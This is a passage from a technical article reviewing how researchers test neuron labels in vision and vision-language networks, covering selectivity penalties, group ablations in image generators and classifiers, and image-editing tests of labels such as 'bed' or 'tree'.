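| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Fell by about 1% |

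Rewarding selectivity was much more damaging. Even the smallest reward significantly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, and a large one reduced it to about 25%. These networks evidently learn more class selectivity than they need.

The result applies to some concept neurons as well as class neurons. In ResNet-20, a penalty that lowered accuracy by only about 2% reduced average selectivity from 0.22 to about 0.01. The fur neuron described earlier has a selectivity of 0.5, so at most about 2% of the neurons in such a network could be as selective. Networks trained with the milder penalties could contain far more such neurons.

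Selectivity can also fall without any loss of information. If a neuron averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on other scenes, adding 10 to its output raises the averages to 16 and 12 and lowers its selectivity from 0.5 to 0.14. The next layer can undo this by subtracting 10. A network could also spread the same class signal over combinations of neurons, where the penalty would not measure it.

Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the penalty had only moved class information from single neurons into combinations of neurons. They compared penalized and ordinary networks using a measure that ignores shifts and rotations of the activations, and still found differences. They also searched for the combination of neurons with the highest possible selectivity, and found that this maximum fell as the penalty grew. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so class information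 may have moved into combinations there. The clearest ablation results from Zhou and Bau come from the last of these layers.

The training experiments don't contradict those ablations, because the experiments and the ablations used different networks. Someone who wants to know why a particular AlexNet misclassifies youth hostels should still examine its bed neuron. But the neuron's importance in that network is not evidence that a bed neuron is the best or only good way to recognize a youth hostel.

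### Selective neurons early in training

It is unclear why networks learn so much selectivity if they can manage with much less. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an answer by following ResNet-50s through 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. They divided the network's layers into four successive modules.

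Selectivity rose sharply in every module during the first epoch. In the first three modules it fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off, but in the last module it stayed high. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective neurons that remain in the earlier modules as "vestigial", left over from a stage when they were more useful.

They tested this in part by ablation. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, while the second module showed this less clearly. Removing random neurons did about equal damage throughout training, and at every stage it did more damage in these three modules than removing selective neurons did. In the last module, however, removing the selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. This difference between modules may explain some of the disagreement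 about selectivity, since much of the evidence that labelled neurons matter comes from late layers.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the first three modules, starting at different points in training. Networks penalized from the beginning were significantly less accurate. Those penalized from the end of the first epoch, or from any of the next four, did almost as well as networks with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs did not help.

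The first epoch is clearly a sensitive period, but a strong penalty on a network that still has random weights may interfere with learning in ways other than removing selectivity. A mild penalty applied from the start made little difference. When the researchers lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs. So the early selective neurons seem to help training but are probably not essential.

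Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early in training the network behaves almost like a linear function, so later layers can reuse simple class signals from earlier ones. In support, they found that the activations of early and late modules were much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards. They say they don't know how the early selectivity improves the final network.

### Newer networks

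In 2025 and 2026, researchers working on vision transformers mostly ablated sets of components instead of single labelled neurons. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) tested circuits, which are connected sets of components that represent a concept, in three transformers. Removing the circuits lowered accuracy by an average of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for random sets of the same size. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) ablated concepts that are learned features, not neurons. It set the ten features most strongly linked to a class to their average values, and CLIP's mean accuracy over 50 random classes fell from 0.60 to 0.22.

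These drops are as striking as those in the older networks, and show that a small part of a transformer can be crucial to recognizing a class. But both methods choose components that are strongly connected to the concept or class under study. As with the ski-resort neurons, it is easier to find important components and then describe them than to start with a clearly described component and show that it matters.

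*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppresses the 10% of units in a model's vision encoder that are most selective for faces, and compares the effect on faces with the effect on other categories. It concludes that the model needs these units to recognize faces and that their role is specific to faces. However, faces are a favourable case because they look alike and differ from most other objects.

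By contrast, *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, a study of radar images, suggests that neurons with a clear label can matter little. Correcting the speckle-selective neurons did not help a transformer to reconstruct a scene. The researchers also chose 64 other neurons in an early layer by estimating how much each one affected the reconstruction. Restoring these to their noise-free values recovered 44.1% of the lost quality on new scenes. When the researchers held the speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values during this repair, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

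The 64 neurons also mattered on images without speckle. Replacing their activations with averages lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042, while the same change to six comparison sets lowered it by at most 0.0018. This is a clear case of neurons that respond strongly to something but contribute little to the output. It differs from the case of the bed neuron because a bed helps identify a bedroom, whereas speckle only obscures the scene.

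Some labelling methods still rely on the assumption that selective neurons are the ones that matter. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* is meant to exclude neurons that contribute nothing to the network's decisions, so it keeps only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is high enough relative to their median. These neurons fire much more for some images than for most. This is a sensible way to find neurons that are easy to describe, but it measures a kind of selectivity, and only an ablation or a similar test could show which of these neurons affect the network's decisions.

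The issue may grow with network size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted the neurons that fire on the same images in separately trained models, including vision models with up to 5 billion weights. The number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so the fraction of its neurons that are shared is about 60% lower. The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective. Larger networks may therefore have more neurons that are easy to label, but those neurons would make up a smaller fraction of the network, and their selectivity alone would not show how much they affect its decisions.

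## What happens when a whole group of neurons is switched off?

Switching off one neuron often changes little because other neurons respond to the same thing, so researchers also switch off whole groups. They have grouped neurons by label, wiring or contribution to the answer. What an ablation can show depends on how they formed the group.

The clearest results come from networks that generate images, because researchers can measure how much of an object remains in the picture.

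### Removing trees from pictures of churches

In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new pictures that resemble its training photographs. This one was trained without labels on 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors. Its 15 convolutional layers turn a list of 512 random numbers into a picture.

A generator's neurons fire before the picture exists, so a "tree" neuron's activation map is part of the calculation that draws a tree, rather than a response to one. Network dissection still works, because it can use a segmentation model to outline the trees in the finished picture and then compare the outlines with the map.

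Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 neurons of one layer by their IoU with trees, set the top 20 to zero and generated 10,000 pictures. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows instead.

This is better evidence for a label than most ablations of classifiers provide. Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by label before measuring any effect, and the ablation removed tree pixels but left other objects alone. However, nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must also help produce trees. The test also relies on a segmentation model both to choose the neurons and to count the pixels, so a consistent mistake, such as marking hedges as trees, could go unnoticed.

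Switching off a single neuron would have been a weaker test than switching off a group. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, the activation of one window neuron predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network often drew large windows while that neuron was inactive.

### Objects that vanish and objects that shrink

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had already removed objects from generated pictures of conference rooms, but they chose most of their groups by effect instead of by label. A neuron can match an object closely without helping to draw it, so they looked for the set of neurons *U* with the largest average causal effect on an object *c*:

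$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here $s_c$ measures how much of the picture the object covers. Forcing the neurons in *U* to a high value produces the picture $x_{\text{on}}$, and setting them to zero produces $x_{\text{off}}$. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, far too many to try, so Bau and colleagues gave each neuron a number between 0 (left alone) and 1 (fully forced), starting from its IoU with the object. They adjusted all 512 numbers together to increase the effect, with a penalty on large values, and kept the 20 neurons with the highest numbers.

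Switching off 20 neurons removed most of the people, curtains and windows from the conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. The result also depended on the type of room. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the network has learned which objects are optional. A conference room needs chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that they always removed 20 neurons, and common objects may have many more. In a generator of living rooms, 65 of the 512 neurons in the corresponding layer matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave at least 45. Removing every neuron that matches an object would help distinguish between the two explanations.

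### Adding a door

Researchers can also force a group of neurons on, which tests whether the group is enough to produce the object. Bau and colleagues set 20 door neurons to a high value at one position in the church generator. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, style and material suited the building, and it worked especially well where there was already a window. It almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

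The same 20 neurons, forced to the same values, can produce different doors or no door. They seem to make a door more likely at a position, while later layers use the surroundings to determine whether one appears and what it looks like. When Bau and colleagues traced the resulting change through the network, it grew until the twelfth layer and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

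### Switching off neurons that spoil pictures

Some generated pictures have flaws, such as smeared or distorted patches. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of the 512 neurons in one layer, and marked 20 neurons because their pictures had noticeable flaws. This took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 pictures on which those 20 neurons were highly active, and compared them with versions generated with the neurons switched off.

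The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. They also asked online workers whether the altered picture looked more realistic than the original.

| Neurons switched off | FID | Altered picture preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| The 20 marked neurons | 27.14 | 72.4% |
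| 20 random neurons | 43.17 | 49.9% |

This result is convincing because Bau and colleagues chose the group from pictures before testing it, and the random control made no difference. The ablation also improved the output, whereas disturbing a network would normally make its pictures worse. The gain for an ordinary picture is probably smaller, because the test used pictures on which the marked neurons were especially active. These neurons share an association with flaws, which is a looser kind of meaning than "tree".

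Flawed pictures also make the neurons' labels less reliable. In an older bedroom generator, distorted pictures caused segmentation errors, and neurons received labels such as "sky" and "ground". Bau and colleagues got fewer irrelevant labels after excluding neurons associated with unrealistic pictures. Pixel counts like the one for trees are therefore reliable only when the generator's pictures are realistic both before and after the ablation.

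### Groups based on wiring or correlation

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) combined clustering, ablation and activation maximization to find out whether ordinary classifiers contain groups of neurons that each do a recognizable part of the task. They formed the groups without using labels.

They first turned each network into a graph, with neurons as points and a link of some strength between pairs of neurons. They set the strengths in two ways:

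- **Weights:** the strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that connect two neurons. This links only neurons in neighbouring layers and requires no images.
- **Correlations:** the strength is the squared rank correlation between the two neurons' activity over a set of images. This can link neurons in any two layers.

Absolute values and squares remove the sign, so a neuron that suppresses another counts as closely linked to it.

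A method called spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It looks for groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with a small normalized cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \overline{X_i})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

The numerator is the total strength of the links that leave the group. The denominator is the total strength of each neuron's links, summed over the neurons in the group. Suppose four neurons form a chain, with link strengths of 5 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 5 between C and D. Cutting the chain in the middle gives (1/11 + 1/11)/2, or 0.09. Cutting off A alone gives (5/5 + 5/17)/2, or 0.65. The method selects the cut with the lower value, so the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}.

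Finding the exact minimum is impractical for a large network, so the algorithm gives each neuron coordinates that tend to place strongly linked neurons close together. It then runs k-means on the coordinates. Hod and colleagues used 32 clusters for networks trained on ImageNet. They clustered either the whole network at once or each layer together with its neighbours. They split any cluster that spanned several layers, so that each group they tested lay within one layer.

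### Testing each cluster against 19 random ones

Hod and colleagues call a cluster important if switching it off lowers overall accuracy. They call it coherent if its neurons respond to something in common, which they measured in three ways:

1. They switched the cluster off and took the difference between the largest and smallest drops in class accuracy. A wide range suggests that the cluster matters more to some classes than to others.
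2. They used activation maximization to find an image that excites the whole cluster, and recorded the total activation it reached. A high score suggests that the neurons respond to related patterns.
3. They ran that image through the network and measured the entropy of its answer, which is low when the network is confident in one class.

For each cluster they repeated the measurements on 19 random sets of neurons, equal in number and from the same layer. If clusters were no different from random sets, a cluster would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. First place becomes a value *p* of 0.025, second place 0.075, and so on up to 0.975 for last place. The Fisher statistic combines the values for all *n* clusters in a network:

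$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

*F* should be about 0.98 by chance. A cluster that comes first adds 3.69 to the sum and one that comes last adds only 0.03, so a few outstanding clusters can outweigh many poor ones. If half the clusters came first and half came last, *F* would be 1.86.

A high *F* therefore doesn't mean that the typical cluster is unusual. For that, Hod and colleagues used an effect measure, the average over clusters of

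$$\frac{2x}{x + \mu}$$

where *x* is the cluster's result and *μ* is the average for its random sets. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value of 1.2 for a single cluster means that its result is 1.5 times the random average.

### The results for VGG-16

The table gives the results for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, with the Fisher statistic first and the effect measure second. In the last column, an effect measure below 1 would indicate coherence.

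| Source of the clusters | Overall accuracy drop | Range of class drops | Activation reached | Entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 2.54 / 1.205 | 0.49 / 0.790 | 1.72 / 1.043 | 1.19 / 0.998 |
| Weights, by layer | 2.15 / 1.168 | 0.56 / 0.825 | 1.90 / 1.076 | 1.06 / 0.991 |
| Correlations, whole network | 1.89 / 1.129 | 0.63 / 0.859 | 1.82 / 1.066 | 1.07 / 1.000 |
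| Correlations, by layer | 1.66 / 1.063 | 0.70 / 0.876 | 1.85 / 1.056 | 0.98 / 1.001 |

The clusters were more important than random sets of neurons, however Hod and colleagues formed them. A single image could also excite a cluster's neurons together somewhat better than a random set. But the clusters were not specific to classes. The images that excited them hardly made the network more confident in any one class, and switching off clusters spread the damage more evenly over the classes than switching off random neurons did.

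These results are consistent with each other if the clusters respond to features that many classes share. Two neurons with strong connections to the same neighbours probably respond to related patterns, such as curves or fur, so one image can excite both. Curves help the network recognize hundreds of classes, so switching off a whole cluster of curve neurons would do widespread damage. Switching off a random set would remove only some of the neurons for any one feature, and the rest could partly compensate. But a random set would mix unrelated neurons, which may make it more likely to include one that a particular class depends on.

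The class result may also depend on depth. Hod and colleagues combined the clusters from all 13 convolutional layers, whereas Zhou and Bau reported striking damage to single classes in the last one. Averaging could easily hide class-specific clusters in that layer. The range of class drops is a noisy measure too, because it depends on only two of the 1,000 classes.

The results were less favourable in a ResNet-18 than in VGG-16. The ResNet-18's Fisher statistic for importance was between 1.29 and 1.42, but its effect measure was slightly below 1. Switching off some of its clusters did unusually large damage, but switching off a typical cluster did no more damage than switching off a random set of neurons.

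Clusters could also look important and coherent because they contain near-copies of the same neuron. Hod and colleagues reply first that clustering by correlations should group copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet correlation-based clusters were not reliably better. Second, they trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or a penalty on large weights, since both methods encourage redundancy. Switching off the typical cluster in these networks did more damage relative to random sets, although the Fisher statistics were mixed. Their activation maximization figures for these networks are identical to their ablation figures, which looks like a copying error, so only the ablation results are useful here.

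The clusters are based on how neurons are connected or how their activations correlate, and they have no concept labels. Finding that a cluster is important is therefore not evidence that the neurons labelled "bed" matter, because those neurons may be spread over several clusters and one cluster may contain neurons with quite different labels. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups worth examining and say that it doesn't identify what a group does. To demonstrate the method on a task with known parts, they trained small networks to add two handwritten digits shown side by side. As hoped, almost every cluster in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image.

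### Pruning artefact neurons in a skin-cancer network

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer and colleagues tested a labelled group of neurons in a VGG-16 that classifies photographs of skin as "melanoma" or "other". Their method, SemanticLens, gives each neuron a vector based on the images that excite it most. They used it to search for neurons that matched artefacts, which are features of the photograph that should not affect the diagnosis. One neuron matched rulers, another blue plasters and another reddened skin. Estimates of relevance suggested that the network used plasters and red skin as strong evidence for "other".

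Dreyer and colleagues labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer as artefact neurons and switched them off without retraining the network. On photographs without artefacts, accuracy on melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The whole test set had 2,533 photographs, and only some showed melanoma, so the gain is at most about 35 photographs and probably far fewer. Without a comparison with switching off 40 random neurons, this gain is weak evidence that the labels mattered.

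In the more informative test, Dreyer and colleagues added artefacts to clean photographs by pasting in rulers and plasters cut from other photographs, or by tinting the whole image red. Pruning the 40 neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes, which suggests that it had other ways of using artefacts. With the red tint, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma photographs still fell by more than 20%.

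The simplest explanation is that the group was incomplete. The other 472 neurons receive the same information from earlier layers, and some may respond partly to redness without matching the words "red skin" well enough to get the label. A polysemantic neuron could easily be missed this way. Even if the labels on the 40 neurons are all correct, the group could still be a poor guide to where the network uses artefacts.

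The red tint may also test how the network responds to the colour of the lesion, because it covered the lesion as well as the skin around it. Adding red made the network misclassify more of the "other" photographs, although it should have made the network choose "other" more often if red skin counts as evidence for that class. The colour of a lesion is a legitimate sign of melanoma, so part of the remaining sensitivity to the tint could come from neurons worth keeping.

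Retraining worked much better. Dreyer and colleagues removed the training photographs that contained artefacts, pasted artefacts at random onto others, and retrained the network, which strongly reduced its sensitivity to all three artefacts. The labelled neurons were still useful, because their top-activating images helped the researchers find the photographs to remove.

### Groups in vision-language models

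Researchers have run similar tests on vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) compared ways of finding the neurons that matter for four tasks: answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, captioning it, and matching it to a description. They used the same 12,000 photographs for every task, and found and tested the neurons on separate photographs.

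HONES, a method from Wang and colleagues, first finds the attention heads whose disruption most reduces performance on a task. It then disrupts those heads and ranks neurons by how much their contribution to the right answer falls. The researchers switched off the top 1% of neurons and measured the relative loss of performance, averaged over the four tasks.

| How they chose the neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
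|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38% | 21.91% |
| Highest average activation | 8.89% | 12.02% |
| At random | 1.21% | 1.97% |

These models can lose many randomly chosen neurons with little harm, so the larger losses depend on which neurons are missing. Switching off highly active neurons did more harm than switching off random ones, but much less than switching off those that HONES chose. Switching off the top neurons in one ranking, based on how selectively neurons fire across tasks, slightly improved performance on some tasks.

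Wang and colleagues also grouped the important neurons by the tasks they served. Switching off a group shared between tasks usually did more damage than switching off a group specific to one task, especially if one of the shared tasks was answering questions. However, their main comparison favours the shared groups, because it shows only the pair of tasks whose shared group did the most damage in each case.

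These neurons belong to the language part of the model and have no concept labels. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing a label. It reports that, across 25 cultural groups and three models, switching off neurons selected for one culture mainly harmed answers about that culture, while switching off random neurons had little effect. The models still answered multiple-choice questions in the right format but chose different, plausible wrong options.

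The vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture, can be much harder to damage. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), one model's encoder had to lose between 8% and 26% of its 239,616 neurons, or about 19,000 to 62,000, before the model failed to perceive pictures properly. A small module that connects the encoder to the language part failed after losing 0.33% to 1.63% of its 9,216 neurons, or about 30 to 150. A group of 20 neurons might matter a great deal in one part of a model and make no visible difference in another.

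### Grouping neurons by what they contribute

A neuron can fire strongly on a photograph without helping the network to classify it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore grouped neurons by their contributions to the output. In its simplest form, the contribution of neuron *k* to a class score *y* is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the score, added up over all positions *p*:

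$$C_k = \sum_p a_k(p)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(p)}$$

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and each unit lowers the score for "black widow" by 2, so its contribution is −20. A second neuron has an activation of only 3, but each unit raises the score by 5, so its contribution is 15. Grouping by activation would favour the first neuron, although switching it off would raise the score. In a linear network, setting a neuron's output to zero lowers the score by exactly its contribution. In a real network, the contribution is an estimate of that change. Melander and colleagues reduced the noise in this estimate by averaging gradients over ten steps between a baseline and the photograph.

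CODEC, a method by Melander and colleagues, records every neuron's contribution to the winning class on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A sparse autoencoder then finds "modes", which are sets of neurons that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder doesn't receive the class names, and a neuron can belong to several modes. To test a class, they took the mode whose strength best tracked that class and switched off its most heavily weighted neurons.

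Removing 2% of the neurons in a ResNet-50, chosen from the two modes that best matched "black widow", sharply reduced accuracy on that class and hardly changed accuracy on other classes. Keeping only those neurons produced a network that could recognize black widows and little else. Over all 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer neurons when groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. The groups became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

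The comparison with activations is fair, since the same kind of autoencoder produced both sets of groups. But Melander and colleagues selected neurons for their estimated effect on the output and then matched them to a class, so some damage to that class was expected. Someone still has to work out what a mode means, as with the clusters from Hod and colleagues. Melander and colleagues highlighted the pixels that drove two modes related to "violin" and found features such as shiny wood and hands.

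The results were weaker for ViT-B, a vision transformer. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so information can bypass any one layer. Switching off an entire layer of one type within a block lowered performance by only about 10%, which limits how much damage switching off any group within that layer could do.

Groups based on contributions still did better than groups based on activations. In the deeper half of the network, switching off the activation-based group for a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these neurons respond to a class but make the network less likely to choose it, much as inhibitory cells in the eye can respond to a feature and suppress it. If so, a label such as "black widow" could correctly describe what a neuron responds to, even though switching the neuron off would make the network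 better at recognizing black widows. The test was small, with ten classes in each of six trials and ten photographs per class.

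## Does ablation show that the label is right?

When switching off a neuron labelled "bed" makes a network worse at recognizing bedrooms, it is tempting to treat the result as proof of the label. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If the neuron detects beds and the network relies on it, switching it off will lower accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels.
2. Switching it off does lower accuracy on those scenes.
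3. Therefore, the neuron detects beds.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Switching off neuron 115 did cause these losses, but switching off a neuron for pillows, blankets or indoor fabric in general could easily have caused them too. The argument holds only if no other plausible label leads to the same prediction. That is rarely true in a classifier, because the things that help to identify a scene tend to appear together.

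Bayes' rule shows how much the ablation should change the odds between two labels:

$$\frac{P(\text{bed}\mid\text{harm})}{P(\text{pillow}\mid\text{harm})} = \frac{P(\text{bed})}{P(\text{pillow})}\times\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{bed})}{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{pillow})}$$

Ablation can rule out labels that have nothing to do with bedrooms, but it can't pick one label from those that do. Suppose the chance of seeing this pattern of harm is 90% for a bed neuron, 85% for a pillow neuron and 5% for a car neuron. Seeing it then multiplies the odds of "bed" against "car" by 18, but the odds of "bed" against "pillow" by only 1.06.

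Measuring accuracy on more classes helps a little. Switching off a neuron that responds to indoor fabric might lower accuracy on fabric shops, which have no beds. But if accuracy on fabric shops stays the same, the neuron could still respond to fabric, because the later layers may use other neurons to recognize those shops.

### What the label describes and what ablation changes

A label describes how the image determines the neuron's activation, while ablation tests what the later layers do with that activation. The difference is easiest to see when the neuron feeds directly into the class scores. If the weight from neuron *k* to class *y* is $w_y$, switching the neuron off changes the score for that class by

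$$\Delta_y(x) = -\,w_y\,a_k(x)$$

A researcher can read the activation $a_k(x)$ without ablating anything, so the only new information from ablation is the weight, which belongs to the later part of the network. With more layers between the neuron and the output, the formula gets more complicated, but ablation still changes nothing before the neuron. It therefore can't show whether the bed or the pillow in a photograph made the neuron fire.

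*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* makes much the same objection to earlier ablation studies, which identify the neurons a network relies on but don't test whether a description of them is accurate. In one of its examples, neuron 39 in a ResNet-50 responds mainly to cats' eyes, and switching it off lowers accuracy mainly on cats and their relatives. The evidence for the label "cat eyes" is a heat map that shows the activity on the eyes. The ablation might have given the same result if the neuron had responded to whiskers.

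Ablation tests a label more directly in a network that generates images, because the neuron's activity helps produce the picture. The label "tree" then means that the neuron helps generate trees, and switching off 20 such neurons removed about half of the tree pixels from pictures of churches. If the neurons generated greenery in general, lawns should have shrunk too. Researchers can check every object in the picture this way. Neurons for beds and pillows would still be hard to tell apart, because a generator that stops producing a bed may also leave out the pillows that would lie on it.

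### Changing the image and watching the neuron

For a classifier, the direct test of a label is to change the image and leave the network alone. A researcher edits concept *c* out of a set of photographs and measures the average fall in the neuron's activation:

$$D_k(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[a_k(x) - a_k(x_{\text{without } c})\big]$$

Labels that lead to the same prediction about ablation now lead to different ones. For a photograph of a bedroom, they might be:

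| Edit | Bed neuron | Pillow neuron | Indoor-fabric neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pillows | Little change | Large fall | Small fall |
| Remove the bed, leave the pillows on the floor | Large fall | Little change | Moderate fall |
| Add heavy curtains | Little change | Little change | Rise |

The test needs a control, such as removing a wardrobe of similar size, because any edit might disturb the neuron. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also points out that something has to fill the gap left by a removed object, and that may introduce a new concept. For instance, removing a bed might reveal a rug, which would keep an indoor-fabric neuron active.

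### MAIA: an agent that runs the experiments

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of work with MAIA, an agent built on the model GPT-4V. MAIA often starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most. It then writes short programs to generate or edit images, and revises its hypothesis based on the resulting activations. For example, it can add antelope horns to a horse, or test whether a neuron responds to a bow tie on a child as well as on a pet.

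Rott Shaham and colleagues tested 100 neurons from each of three vision networks. They compared MAIA's descriptions with those from MILAN and, for a quarter of the neurons, with those of human experts who used the same tools. The test had three steps:

1. For each description, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should excite the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, which gave a pool of 42 prompts per neuron.
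2. Another copy of GPT-4 matched each description with the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst.
3. An image generator made the pictures, and the researchers measured how strongly they activated the neuron.

MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' descriptions. The results were similar for artificial neurons that the researchers built to detect a known concept.

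This is a stronger test than asking people whether a label fits the top-activating images, because the pictures are new. But it mostly ranks the descriptions against each other. If every method called a pillow neuron "bed", the pool would be full of beds with pillows on them, and the wrong label would still score well. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test is informative only if the descriptions lead to relevant prompts. They also found that MAIA needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images.

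An agent that runs experiments doesn't necessarily produce better labels. MAIA was one of the methods that did worse than Linear Explanations in the crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Later agents have kept MAIA's image editing. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), has a similar tool for making controlled comparisons. The agent in *AnyBottle* can also edit images, but its instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits at a time, so small samples may still be a problem.

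### LINE: erasing the labelled object

LINE uses a language model to propose labels and generated pictures to score them. One advantage over ablation is that it compares rival labels for the same neuron. For the neuron it labelled "weightlifting", pictures of weightlifting scored 1.46, pool tables 0.88, barbells 0.62 and flat surfaces 0.11. These scores are good evidence against "flat surface", but they don't explain why the neuron responds to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that the search stayed on weightlifting and did not cover other things the neuron might respond to.

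A label can also score well and still explain little of the neuron's ordinary behaviour. On average, a picture generated from LINE's label had a 95% chance of exciting the neuron more than a random photograph did. But over whole collections of photographs, the correlation between the neuron's activation and how well the label fitted the photograph was only about 0.05. This is probably partly because most photographs don't contain the concept, while the activation still varies among them. A model judged the fit, which also adds some error. The three rival methods had even lower average correlations.

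Zaigrajew and colleagues then tested some labels by editing photographs that strongly activated neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. They used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object and keep the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano brought one neuron's activation close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. A third neuron became less active when the editing model altered or removed a barometer.

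These results support the labels, but they are individual examples. Zaigrajew and colleagues give no overall success rate. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something unrelated, so a person had to inspect the pictures. For one neuron, the activation rose in one photograph out of six. Some edited pictures had a different resolution from the originals, which could lower the activation regardless of what the model removed. Removing a different object of similar size would have helped measure these side effects.

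Even when an edit is perfect, the result can fit more than one label. Removing a steam train also removes the steam, so the neuron might respond to the steam alone. A researcher could check this by removing only the steam, or by replacing the steam engine with a diesel one.

### Select, Hypothesize and Verify: generating the concept

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests labels by adding the concept instead of removing it. For each neuron, it takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most and crops them to the most active area. A clustering program sorts the crops into groups and chooses the number of groups by how compact and well separated they are. CLIP then matches each group with two concepts from a fixed list, so a polysemantic neuron can get separate labels for the different things it responds to.

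To verify a label, a text-to-image model generates *n* pictures of the concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that excite the neuron above a threshold $T_k$, which only 1% of ordinary photographs exceed:

$$\text{activation rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a_k(x_i) > T_k\big]$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

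For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, the top-activating images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron's activation rate was 98% for the curly coats and 26% for the beards, compared with 1% for ordinary photographs. The rate for beards may be that high because some of the generated beards were curly. Ablation could hardly have separated the two labels if the same dogs have both features.

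On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of words. But the method discards labels that score below the initial average and then recalculates the average. Without this verification step, the rate was 72.9%, so nearly half of the lead seems to come from discarding low-scoring labels. This is a sensible way to avoid bad labels, but it doesn't show that the method's initial labels are that much better.

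Neither the activation rate nor the *CoSy* benchmark can detect a label that is too narrow. The activation rate also depends on the image generator. It was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images and 84.4% for one trained on scenes, and the pictures generated for the satellite network looked very different from real satellite images.

Generating an image of a concept tests whether the concept is enough to excite the neuron, and erasing the concept from a photograph tests whether the neuron's response depended on it. A label that passes both tests has much better support than a label that passes only one.

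### Neurons that respond to something missing

All these methods look for things that raise a neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues instead studied neurons whose activation falls when a concept is added to an image. They say that such a neuron encodes the concept's absence. A network can build one by giving it a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps it active when the concept is absent.

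Suppose that *b* measures the evidence for a bed and *h* the evidence for hospital equipment, and that a neuron outputs

$$a = \max(0,\, b - h)$$

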